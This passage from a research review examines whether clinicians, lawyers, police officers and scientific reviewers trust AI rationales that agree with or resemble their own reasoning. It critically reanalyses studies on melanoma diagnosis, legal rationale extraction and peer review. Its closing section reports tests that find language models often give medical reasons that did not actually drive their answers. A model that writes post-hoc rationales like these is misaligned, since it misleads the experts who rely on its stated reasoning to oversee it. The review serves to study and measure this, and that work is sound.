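Trust averaged 7.55 out of 10 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the system's and 4.8 when it did not. These averages combine the second and third phases, so half of the ratings were for diagnoses given without reasons, and clinicians can distrust a system that disagrees with them without reading its reasons.

Adding reasons changed trust much less. Chanda and colleagues report an average increase of 17.5%, but the average score rose only from about 6.7 to just under 7. The larger figure appears to be an average of the percentage changes for individual readings, which exaggerates increases. If one score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, even though the average score stays the same. Practice with the lesions and the system may also have raised trust, since everyone saw the explanations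 last.

The 2.75-point gap doesn't show how much trust agreement creates, because Chanda and colleagues compared the system's diagnosis with the one clinicians gave *after* seeing it. Some clinicians may have adopted its diagnosis because they already trusted the system.

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to set the remaining radiation dose for past patients, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. Nine doctors each considered eight lung cancer patients, and eight doctors each considered nine liver cancer patients. The closer a doctor's final dose was to the recommendation, the more they trusted it, with correlations of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver. The problem is again that the doctors had seen the recommendation before they settled on the final dose.

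Niraula and colleagues also found signs that evaluators preferred familiar treatment. For the liver patients, evaluators were more confident in doses closer to the standard one (a correlation of 0.48). For the lung patients, the relationship was clear only when the researchers left out two evaluators who never changed a decision. Confidence in standard care may be sensible, since doctors have far more evidence about it.

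In studies of this kind, agreement on the diagnosis can easily be mistaken for agreement on the reasons. In the melanoma study, the average overlap was 0.46 when both parties said melanoma and 0.23 when both said nevus. The average for all 1,089 readings was 0.27, which implies an overlap of only about 0.04 where they disagreed. Correlating trust with overlap across all the readings would have shown a much stronger link, mostly because the low-overlap cases were the ones in which the clinician rejected the diagnosis.

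Greater trust did not clearly make the clinicians better at diagnosis. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and nevi, was 66.2% when they worked alone, 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw its reasons. The increase from adding reasons could easily be due to chance. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without reasons and 67.9% with them, which could also be due to chance.

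A later version of the system did better. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested it with 76 dermatologists and recorded their eye movements. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% when they saw the system's reasons, but individual results varied, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same.

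The dermatologists' eyes also stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system, as would be expected if people examine a case less closely once a model has agreed with them. But their eyes stopped at more points on difficult lesions too, and those lesions produce more disagreements, so eye movements alone cannot show whether agreement made the dermatologists look less closely.

### Studies that record the first opinion

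To test whether agreement raises trust, researchers need to know what a clinician thought before seeing the model's answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied this effect in triage, where clinicians decide how urgently a patient needs care and what kind. Mental health professionals and psychology students read short case descriptions and received recommendations from a mock AI system. They were more inclined to trust and accept recommendations that agreed with their initial diagnosis. Participants who claimed greater expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that contradicted their judgment.

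Bashkirova and Krpan's use of a mock-up system is a strength because it let them control what the system recommended. Including students makes the study less informative about experienced clinicians, although the result for self-declared experts suggests that expertise may strengthen the tendency. The experiment looked at matching and mismatching diagnoses, so it provides little evidence about clinicians who accept a diagnosis but dislike the reasons given for it.

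Pathologists show a similar pattern with numerical judgments. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. This percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, assessed the same images with a real model's estimate on the screen.

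Rosbach and colleagues studied what they call false confirmation, in which a model's mistake supports the expert's own. They selected cases where the expert's first estimate, the model's estimate and the expert's final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. In these cases, for each additional point between the model's estimate and the expert's first one, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the model's.

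That result alone does not demonstrate confirmation bias, as Rosbach and colleagues recognise. A pathologist who always moved 39% of the way towards the model's estimate would produce the same pattern. If she starts at 40 and the model gives 50, she ends at 43.9, 6.1 points short of the model. If the model gives 80, she ends at 55.6, 24.4 points short. Her answers produce exactly the slope of 0.61, even though she gives near and distant advice the same weight.

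Experts seemed to rely on the model more when its estimate was close to their own first estimate. When the two were within 15 points of each other, the model's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's had 0.25. When they were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the model and 0.47 for the expert.

This result is suggestive but has some weak points. When two estimates are within 15 points of each other, it is hard to determine statistically which one the expert followed. Rosbach and colleagues also required errors to be in the same direction for the near cases but not for the distant ones. The difference is smaller on a simpler measure. Experts moved an average of 55% of the way to the model's estimate when it was near and 49% when it was distant.

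The difference in confidence is more striking. Experts rated their confidence at 3.87 out of 5 when the model's estimate was near their own and 3.24 when it was not, though every final answer in both groups was wrong by more than five points.

People can reasonably feel surer when a second opinion agrees with their own, because two people who independently get the same result are less likely to be wrong. This depends on the two making different mistakes. In the near cases, the pathologist and the model had erred in the same direction, so she saw no disagreement that might have alerted her to the error.

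For half of the images, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown. Under this time pressure, they moved further towards the model's estimate overall (55% of the way, against 49% without the countdown), but its closeness to their own estimate mattered somewhat less. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias may have partly displaced confirmation bias. Reviewers who grade hundreds of rationales against a deadline could be affected similarly, so a study of hurried reviewers might underestimate the effect of resemblance.

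Rosbach and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that fit these results. In one, by Rosenbacke, doctors assessed the risk that ear infections would return. Almost none changed a wrong judgment once the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. In the other, Wysocki and colleagues studied decisions about whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Clinicians used the model's explanations to justify what they had already decided, but kept their view when the explanations contradicted it.

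The COVID-19 study comes closest to the question about reasons because it concerns how clinicians used explanations. But an explanation that contradicts a clinician's reasoning usually also supports a different decision. To separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the decision, researchers would have to show clinicians explanations that support their decisions with unfamiliar reasoning.

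### The same habit without a model

Clinicians favour information that confirms their diagnosis even when no AI is involved. *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists’ Diagnostic Reasoning* (Neal, MacLean and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 149 and 131 licensed American psychologists. The psychologists read a short description of a man whose symptoms could fit either alcohol use disorder or antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of violating other people's rights. They ranked the possible diagnoses and then chose a piece of information to test the one they had ranked first.

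A psychologist who favoured a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder could ask whether the man had disregarded the rights of others since the age of 15, which Neal and colleagues counted as confirmatory, or whether a substance use disorder might explain his symptoms, which they counted as disconfirmatory. In the first experiment, 92% chose the confirmatory question. In the second, the psychologists made three such choices in a row. The shares choosing the confirmatory question were 90%, 84% and 77%, and two-thirds of the psychologists chose it every time.

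These percentages probably overstate the bias. A pattern going back to age 15 is one of the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, so the answer "no" would count heavily against the diagnosis. The question meant to disconfirm the diagnosis is less decisive than it looks, because many people have both disorders. The psychologists also got no answers between choices, and in practice they could have asked both questions. The experiments do show that psychologists prefer to start with questions about the diagnosis they already have in mind.

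A rationale that supports the reader's own diagnosis lists the evidence she would have looked for first. In the sepsis example, a doctor who suspects sepsis would look for a fever and a fast heart rate, and the familiar rationale includes both. This is a plausible reason for clinicians to give higher marks to reasoning like their own, but the psychologists were choosing information and did not rate anyone's reasoning.

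In the second experiment, the forensic psychologists also rated themselves slightly less susceptible to confirmation bias than their colleagues, at 31 versus 35 on a scale of 0 to 100. Asking reviewers to watch for their own bias may therefore help less than one would hope.

### Explanations in clinical language

Clinicians also follow advice more readily when its explanation is in clinical terms. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about patients in short case descriptions before and after seeing a model's advice. Some advice was a bare result, some came with SHAP, a method that gives each input a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down, and the rest included a clinical explanation. Clinicians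 accepted the advice with a clinical explanation more than the other two kinds.

The experiment is more informative than a survey of preferences because it measured what clinicians did with the advice. But clinical explanations differ from SHAP charts in ways other than their resemblance to medical reasoning. They can give the reason an input matters, and doctors can read them without learning a new kind of chart. At most, the result shows that clinicians respond to explanations that match expert reasoning.

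Studies that ask clinicians directly about their preferences tend to be small. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) asked ten clinicians to compare SHAP with two other kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients need a hospital bed. Only two of them took part in the think-aloud sessions that supplied the detailed comments. A study this small can't show how common a preference is, though it can suggest what to test.

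SHAP charts can also seem familiar to clinicians when the top-ranked inputs are the ones they expect. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), an interview study with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, many participants felt that the SHAP explanations matched their clinical experience. One approved of a chart that ranked NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, as the most important input: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was, though a brief explanation cleared up most of the confusion about the charts.

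A clinician can recognise a familiar name, such as NT-proBNP, at the top of a chart before she understands what the bars measure. A chart that put NT-proBNP near the bottom could be just as faithful to a different model that relied mainly on another input, but it would not match her first guess.

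## Do lawyers, analysts and scientific reviewers do the same?

Lawyers, analysts and scientific reviewers probably also favor explanations that mirror their own reasoning to some extent, but the evidence is thinner than for clinicians. Police officers trust a system more when its advice fits their professional judgment, and scientists rate a study's methods more highly when they agree with its results. Both findings concern agreement with a conclusion. Chanda and colleagues recorded each expert's own reasons for a melanoma diagnosis before showing the system's, but the main studies of these other groups did not take this step, so they give only indirect evidence about whether experts favor reasons similar to their own. Research on judges also raises the possibility that experts do not act on the reasons they give.

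### Law professors who preferred AI answers

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, found that law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues', which suggests that lawyers don't strongly favour the work of people trained like themselves. Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools, who all taught contracts from the same casebook, wrote short answers to questions that first-year students might ask in office hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and NotebookLM, a Google AI tool that could consult the casebook, answered the same 40 questions. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between unlabelled answers, each time picking the one they would rather give a student.

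When 16 professors compared a colleague's answer with an AI system's, they picked the AI answer 75% of the time. Each professor chose the AI answer at least 56% of the time. They judged that 12% of their colleagues' answers would harm a student's learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI answers.

The instructions put the colleagues at a disadvantage by telling them to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. Longer answers tended to win, but length and six other features of the writing explained only part of the AI systems' advantage. The sample was also small and selective, since only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part.

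The result counts against the idea that professors favor colleagues' answers out of loyalty, but it doesn't count against the idea that they favor answers resembling their own reasoning. An AI answer can be closer to a professor's reasoning than a colleague's hurried answer is. A model trained on a lot of legal writing may well produce the textbook analysis that most contracts teachers would give if they had more time.

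Salinas and colleagues tried to separate shared standards from private taste by checking how often professors who saw the same pair of answers made the same choice. Some agreement would occur even if the professors had nothing in common except a liking for AI answers. If two professors each pick Gemini's answer 76% of the time, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, the share of pairs on which they agree will be

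0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 0.64.

Actual agreement averaged about 77% for policy questions, 68% for questions about a particular case or statute, and 65% for both legal doctrine and hypothetical cases. By this rough calculation, the professors clearly share a standard for policy questions, but they agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance on hypothetical cases, where students have to apply the law to new facts. Salinas and colleagues, who calculated a minimum for each question separately, are more confident that a shared standard exists in every category.

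Personal taste could therefore still play a part, and the existing data might show whether it did. Each professor answered ten of the questions before judging. Professors never judged their own answers, but they probably judged pairs of other people's answers to some of the same questions. For those pairs, researchers could measure which answer was closer to the judge's own and check whether the judge tended to pick it.

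### A legal expert who rejected faithful fragments

Legal experts may also reject a rationale that does well on tests of faithfulness. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of someone's rights. They used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages that mattered most to each prediction. MaRC looks for a short set of passages that preserves the prediction when everything else is blank and whose removal weakens it. ISR tries several ways of scoring how important each word is and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

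Two lawyers took part in the evaluation. Expert A read the facts of ten cases, knowing that the Court had found a violation in each, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B then saw only the passages selected by Expert A, MaRC or ISR, and judged for each case whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer that one had occurred.

The table sets Expert B's verdicts beside the results of two faithfulness tests. In this version of the tests, higher is better on both.

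| Method | Sufficiency for the model | Comprehensiveness for the model | Cases in which Expert B answered no to both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random choice of words | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |

Namazov and colleagues describe Expert A's passages as far more sufficient than either method's. But many of the model's passages were not recognisable as reasoning of any kind. From a dispute about a flat in Moscow, ISR extracted "for the flat", "f . and the" and "000 . 8 . on 28". A lawyer of any school would mark these down, so we can't conclude from this result that lawyers reject a model's real reasons and approve of reasons like their own.

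Expert A, by contrast, had chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches that told the story in order. The human and machine passages therefore differed in readability, completeness and resemblance to a lawyer's reasoning, and Expert B could presumably tell at a glance which ones a person had chosen. A simple control would be to cut Expert A's passages into fragments like the machine's. If Expert B rejected those too, familiarity with the reasoning could not be the explanation. Researchers could also expand each machine fragment to its full sentence and ask Expert B again.

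Sufficiency also means different things in the two evaluations. Passages are sufficient for the model if they produce nearly the same prediction as the full text, and for Expert B if a lawyer could infer a violation from them. A model may react to names, dates and parts of phrases that happen to be more common in cases with violations. A faithful rationale would then consist of those fragments, and Expert B would be right to reject them as legal grounds. The low mark would reflect a fault in the model, which the rationale had correctly exposed.

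Even the claim that MaRC's rationales are the most faithful is uncertain. Its designers built it to optimise properties very close to those the two tests measure, which gave it an advantage. In another test, Namazov and colleagues removed the words each method ranked highest, retrained the model on what was left, and measured how much worse it became. ISR did better than MaRC on this test, but neither came first.

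One person gave all the verdicts on the ten cases, although the title refers to legal experts and four of them developed the guidelines over twelve pilot decisions. Another lawyer might have been more lenient with MaRC, since the contracts professors disagreed about roughly a third of the pairs of answers to hypothetical questions, but "f . and the" is unlikely to persuade anyone.

### Marks for reasoning like the Court's

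In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (August 2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent human rights cases about freedom of expression and asked it to reason about each one and predict the Court's decision. The reasoning was readable because GPT-5.4, a current language model, wrote it in full sentences. The Court decides such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom of expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

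Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, scored how comprehensively the model carried out each step compared with the Court's own assessment, which they had in front of them. The marks therefore measured something close to expert alignment, with the Court as the expert, rather than how closely the model's reasoning matched each student's own.

The model received one of three sets of instructions. With no guidance on how to reason, it scored an average of 3.95 out of 5 and predicted 82% of the decisions correctly. With an expert's description of the four steps, it scored 4.45, but its accuracy was 77%. When it worked out the steps from the Court's official guide, it scored 4.22, also with 77% accuracy. Across 60 pieces of reasoning, the students' marks had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether the prediction was correct. The average mark was 4.27 for reasoning that led to a correct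 prediction and 4.20 for reasoning that led to a wrong one.

This is a warning, though a fairly weak one, against treating a good mark for legal reasoning as a sign that the answer is right. The study had little chance of finding a link between the two, because only about a dozen of the 60 predictions were wrong and most of the marks were 4 or 5. The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have done as well as GPT-5.4 did with the better instructions. With 60 independent pieces of reasoning, a correlation of 0.08 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. The range here is probably wider, because the 60 pieces came from 22 cases and so were not independent.

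The law students gave the model's reasoning almost the same average marks whether or not it had reached the Court's decision, whereas clinicians' trust in the melanoma system depended heavily on whether it agreed with their diagnosis. Perhaps the students could separate the reasons from the outcome because they were scoring four specified steps against a written reference. Or they may have had less at stake, since they had not committed to a decision of their own.

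A model graded on how closely its reasoning resembles the Court's can lose marks because it reasoned badly or because it had different evidence. In one case, a prisoner in Turkey complained about restrictions on printed material sent to him. GPT-5.4 scored only 2 on the last step because it missed what the Court saw as the practical problem, which was that prison staff would have to check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. Raina and colleagues suggest that the Court was using tacit knowledge of how prisons have to work, and it seems fair to criticize the model for missing this. On whether the restriction was lawful, however, the Court relied partly on the fact that the parties did not dispute it, and the model may not have had this information.

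Experts do not reward everything that looks like legal reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did well on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but the official examiners failed all their written judgments for faults including incorrect citations and weak arguments. A language model also graded the answers, and its evaluations often differed from the examiners'. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, using a rubric written for the particular task most improves agreement between automatic and human graders.

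Newer models might well pass the exam, so the failures are of limited interest now, but they show that specialists can find serious faults in a text written as a legal judgment. Karp and colleagues did not vary how closely the judgments resembled the examiners' own reasoning, so the exam cannot show whether the examiners would have missed the same faults in a more familiar argument.

### The reasons judges give and the decisions they make

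A legal rationale normally states a rule and applies it to the facts. Lawyers know this form from judges' opinions. But experiments on judges suggest that their decisions depend on more than the rule and the facts.

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published two experiments, in 2016 and 2024, in which professional judges and then law students decided a war crimes case. The researchers varied how strongly precedent favoured one side and how sympathetic the defendant appeared. The judges were more inclined than the students to rule for a sympathetic defendant and less influenced by precedent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiments with GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. One explanation they considered was that the model had naively accepted the "official story" told by judges and commentators, that judges follow the law and do not make it.

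Critics objected that a war crimes appeal was not a typical case, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, turned to an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann about an ordinary car accident. A passenger had $750,000 in damages for pain, disfigurement and similar harms. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, and 61 American federal judges had to decide which law applied. Some judges had to use Wyoming's rule, which selects the state where the accident happened, and others South Dakota's more flexible standard, which in this experiment pointed to the state where both parties lived. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more deserving.

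The judges reached the result the experimenters considered legally correct only 52% of the time. Sympathy for one of the parties made no clear difference. But only 31% of the judges applied the Kansas limit, although the law required it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman her full compensation. This would also explain why the shortfall was larger under South Dakota's flexible standard (17 percentage points) than under Wyoming's rule (8 points), since a flexible standard gives judges more room to avoid a result they dislike.

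GPT-5, reading the same materials 200 times, reached the correct result every time.

Posner and Saran quote one of the judges, who was applying South Dakota law to two people from Nebraska. The judge cites the leading South Dakota case and notes that the trip began in Nebraska and should have ended there. This is a competent legal argument for applying Nebraska law, but Nebraska law was also the one with no limit on damages, so a judge who cared only about the victim's compensation could have written the same opinion. As with the fever rationale for the sepsis alert, a reader cannot tell from the text which reason was decisive.

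The experiment was in effect a perturbation test, which changed the facts to see whether the decisions changed as the stated law required. Reading opinions cannot show this. GPT-5 passed the test but the judges as a group did not, so a rationale citing only the law would describe GPT-5's behaviour in this case better than the judges'. The same rationale might have been misleading from GPT-4o, an older model that tended to avoid the damages limit much as the judges did.

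Posner and Saran's explanation of what moved the judges fits a pattern that was already in the data, and the pattern is weak. When the different versions of the case are weighted equally, about 35% of the judges' decisions applied the limit. Following the law would have produced 50%, which is just inside the margin of error. The judges also tended to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, whichever state's courts they were supposed to be sitting in, and this simpler habit could explain the results. South Dakota's standard may also allow the discretion that the experimenters counted as error.

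The two sets of experiments had conflicting results on the influence of sympathy, but in both, judges followed the law less closely than their profession's account of judging implies. This complicates the idea of a rationale that "resembles" expert reasoning. If a judge grades a model's opinion highly because it argues as judges do, the opinion resembles the reasons judges publish, but it may not resemble how they decide.

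Researchers who ask experts for their reasons face the same difficulty. A doctor may first become alarmed because a patient looks grey and is unusually quiet, but write down fever and a fast heart rate. If a model's rationale also cited fever and a fast heart rate, a study comparing it with her written reasons would record a close match, even though the model had missed what prompted her suspicion.

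It is also unclear which kind of reasoning a model should copy. Legal realists hold that judges depart from strict rules for moral and practical reasons, and that the law develops and keeps public support partly because they do. On that view, a model that follows the rules perfectly might be a worse judge than the judges whose opinions it learned from. Supporters of the shared-knowledge view would have to say whether a profession's tested knowledge lies in its stated criteria or in its members' practice, since the two can differ.

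### Police officers, and what is missing on analysts

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) came closer to separating advice from the reasons for it. The researchers asked 124 Dutch police officers to imagine responding to a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. The researchers knew from earlier interviews with police which place officers would expect. For the robbery, that was the place near the highway, because cash machine robbers usually escape in fast cars.

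Chance decided whether the system recommended the expected place and whether it gave a reason. The reasons came from police officers' own comments. For the place near the highway, the system explained that suspects of robberies "often flee via the highway". The officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7, and their 294 responses gave these averages:

| Recommendation | No reason given | Reason given |
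|---|---|---|
| Fits police judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Goes against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the expected recommendation more, a statistically clear difference. Giving a reason had no clear effect. The 0.25-point increase for unexpected recommendations could easily be due to chance.

The top row is the most relevant to resemblance. The officers received advice they would expect, with a reason their own colleagues had supplied, and trusted it no more than the same advice without a reason. The reason may have told them nothing new, since an officer who sees a recommendation to wait by the highway can work out the reason herself, as dermatologists can when they look at a highlighted part of a lesion.

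But the experiment compared a familiar reason with no reason. Measuring a resemblance effect would require giving some officers an unfamiliar reason for recommending the same place, such as a pattern in traffic-camera data that no officer would normally consult. Those officers might trust the recommendation less, and the existing results cannot rule this out.

Selten and colleagues interpret the difference between the rows as confirmation bias. But the officers had been given no evidence of the system's reliability, and the scenarios didn't establish which place was right. An experienced officer who knows nothing about a new system's record may be justified in trusting it less when it contradicts her. Agreement was also measured indirectly, because the researchers relied on what other officers had told them and did not record each participant's first choice. Participants rated the expected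 places as fitting their judgment better, but the ratings overlapped a good deal, so the effect of real agreement could be larger than the table suggests.

Working out where a getaway car will go is a little like an analyst's work, but the police officers rated their trust in a recommendation and did not grade a written analysis. The finance professionals in *PRBench* wrote criteria for good answers, which shows what they value, but the benchmark did not test whether each of them favoured answers that reasoned as they would. Neither study directly tests how intelligence analysts, forecasters or credit analysts grade a model's reasons, and applying the results for clinicians or police to these groups would be guesswork.

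Forecasters would be especially good subjects for such a test, because their forecasts can eventually be checked against events. A group of them could estimate the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, write down their reasons, and then grade several rationales for the same estimate, some close to their own reasoning and some not. With enough questions, researchers could check whether the rationales with high marks had come from the more accurate forecasters. Credit analysts' marks would have to be compared with a perturbation test instead, because a lender's stated reasons have to describe what the model used.

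### How scientists review research

Experiments on peer review are indirect evidence about AI rationales, but they are very useful because researchers can give reviewers the same paper with different results.

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers for a psychology journal versions of a manuscript that described identical procedures but differed in their results. Some versions supported the theory that the reviewers were likely to favour, and others contradicted it. Reviewers gave the contradicting versions much lower marks, even for the methods, which were the same. Reviewers who read the same version also agreed little with one another.

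Jonathan Koehler found a similar pattern in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). Graduate students in the sciences, and practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception, rated research reports more highly when the findings agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger for broad judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for narrow ones, such as whether the researchers had randomly assigned participants to groups.

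Koehler also pointed out that such reviewers might be reasoning well, which a calculation with invented numbers can show. A reviewer is 80% sure that a treatment works, and she thinks that half of all studies are sound. Sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 50% of the time. For this reviewer, the chance that a sound study reports a benefit is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

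compared with 0.5 for a flawed study. If a study reports a benefit, the probability that it is sound is therefore 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%. If it reports no benefit, the probability is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. She has good grounds to think less of the second study before she reads a word about its methods.

This defence becomes weaker the more a reviewer can learn by reading. Mahoney's reviewers had the full procedures, so they should have needed the results much less as a clue to the experiment's quality. The same applies to a doctor who grades a model's reasons. If she thinks the diagnosis is wrong, she may reasonably suspect the reasons too. But if a hospital asks her to mark the diagnosis and the reasoning separately and then adds the marks together, it may count a single disagreement twice.

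Neither experiment varied the reasoning while keeping the conclusion the same, so they show only that agreeing with a conclusion can affect how people rate the way it was reached.

A large study of grant applications seems at first to suggest the opposite. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 researchers each score 15 randomly assigned medical research proposals. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field and to highly novel proposals.

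This result does not contradict Mahoney's or Koehler's, because a proposal can be close to a reviewer's field and still conflict with her views. A diabetes specialist may think that a diabetes proposal's whole approach is mistaken. The most likely explanation is that specialists notice more weaknesses in work they know well, although rivalry for funding could also make them harsher.

The same thing could happen with AI rationales. An intensive-care doctor who always starts from lactate knows which conditions other than sepsis can raise it. She may therefore be the strictest judge of a rationale based on lactate, while a colleague who rarely uses the test may accept it without question. Similarity to a reviewer's own reasoning would then make a rationale easier to accept but also make its gaps easier to see. These effects could cancel out, so a study might find no average difference even if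 both were present. Researchers could separate them by planting a small error in some of the rationales and checking who notices it.

The penalty for novelty is more worrying for a model with an unusual but valid reason, such as the time of a laboratory test. Reviewers might mark that reason down for being strange, and it would not benefit from avoiding a specialist's scrutiny, because nobody specializes in that kind of reason.

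### People who rejected their own arguments

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues had people evaluate their own arguments as if someone else had written them, so the arguments matched the reviewer's reasoning about as closely as an explanation can. Participants solved a set of reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then read what they believed were other people's answers and arguments, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and showed a different answer as the one the participant had given.

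Some people noticed that the argument was their own. Of those who did not, more than half rejected it, although they had written it a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer, so they were not simply dismissing anything that came from another person. They seem to have examined the argument more critically when they thought it was someone else's, and they were sometimes right to reject it.

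The argument matched the participants' own reasoning word for word and still did not persuade most of them, but it also supported an answer that they believed they had not chosen. The result is therefore weaker evidence against a simple resemblance effect than it first appears. Apparent disagreement usually outweighed resemblance, much as disagreement was the main influence on clinicians' trust in the melanoma system.

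The people who missed the swap were probably not typical either. People who understood their own argument well would be more likely to recognise it, so many of those who missed the swap may have been partly guessing. They were also not experts judging cases in their own profession. A dermatologist who has explained thousands of diagnoses in much the same way might find her own argument persuasive no matter who appeared to have written it, or she might recognise it immediately.

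A version for experts could remove the apparent disagreement by keeping the conclusion the same. A doctor would explain a diagnosis and, some weeks later, grade several rationales for it, all presented as a model's. One would be her own, reworded so that she did not recognise it. The others would come from colleagues, who would grade the same set.

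## Can experts tell a faithful rationale from an unfaithful one?

Experts probably can't tell a faithful rationale from an unfaithful one by reading alone, but nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle it. Researchers would need to establish what drives a model's answers, show the model's rationales to doctors or lawyers, and check whether those experts rate the faithful ones higher. So far, they have mostly done the two halves separately. They have tested medical rationales for faithfulness without asking physicians to judge them, and they have asked graduates from an online panel or specialists in language models to judge a model's reasoning. The study by Yeo and colleagues comes closest to this experiment with working professionals, and its four specialists agreed no better than chance about which explanation was more faithful.

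### Removing the evidence that a rationale cites

If a model names a fever as the reason for its answer, a tester can remove the fever from the record and see whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to three 2025 models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

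1. The model answered a multiple-choice question in up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question.
2. The testers blanked out one of those quotations and asked the question again.
3. If the answer changed, they counted the step as causal.
4. They repeated this for every step.

Only 10% to 12% of the steps changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence, though not proof, that the models often wrote their reasons to fit an answer they had reached some other way.

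The figure probably makes the rationales look worse than they are. One question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and a characteristic blood smear. The model's first reasoning step quoted "recurrent bacterial infections", so the testers blanked out those words. But the next sentence still mentioned the baby's repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections, so a model that relied heavily on the infections could still have used them to reach the same answer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) note more generally in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that removing one step cannot show whether the step was unnecessary or the remaining text repeats it. Testers would have to remove several pieces of evidence together.

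Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but they compared percentages of two groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Removing a step made 5% of the right answers wrong (about five questions) and corrected 31% of the wrong ones (two or three), so its accuracy fell from 92% to 90%.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 exam questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the testers removed each concept from the question in turn:

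causal faithfulness score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer / all cited concepts

The average score was 23.3%. In one case, about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited all three findings. Removing the jaw and palate findings from the question did not change its answer, but removing the heart defect did. Bolla and colleagues also count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a causal concept. That was the model's own diagnosis and does not appear in their summary of the question, so it is unclear what they removed.

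Surprisingly, correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones, at 21.2% against 39.8%. Bolla and colleagues suggest that the models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical language. A more innocent explanation is that correct answers often have more evidence than they need. Almost anyone would diagnose sepsis in a patient with a fever, a fast heart rate, low blood pressure and high lactate. A good doctor would keep that diagnosis if any one of the four findings were removed, so her reasons would score zero on this test. Consistent with this, scores were lowest on the questions that most models found easy.

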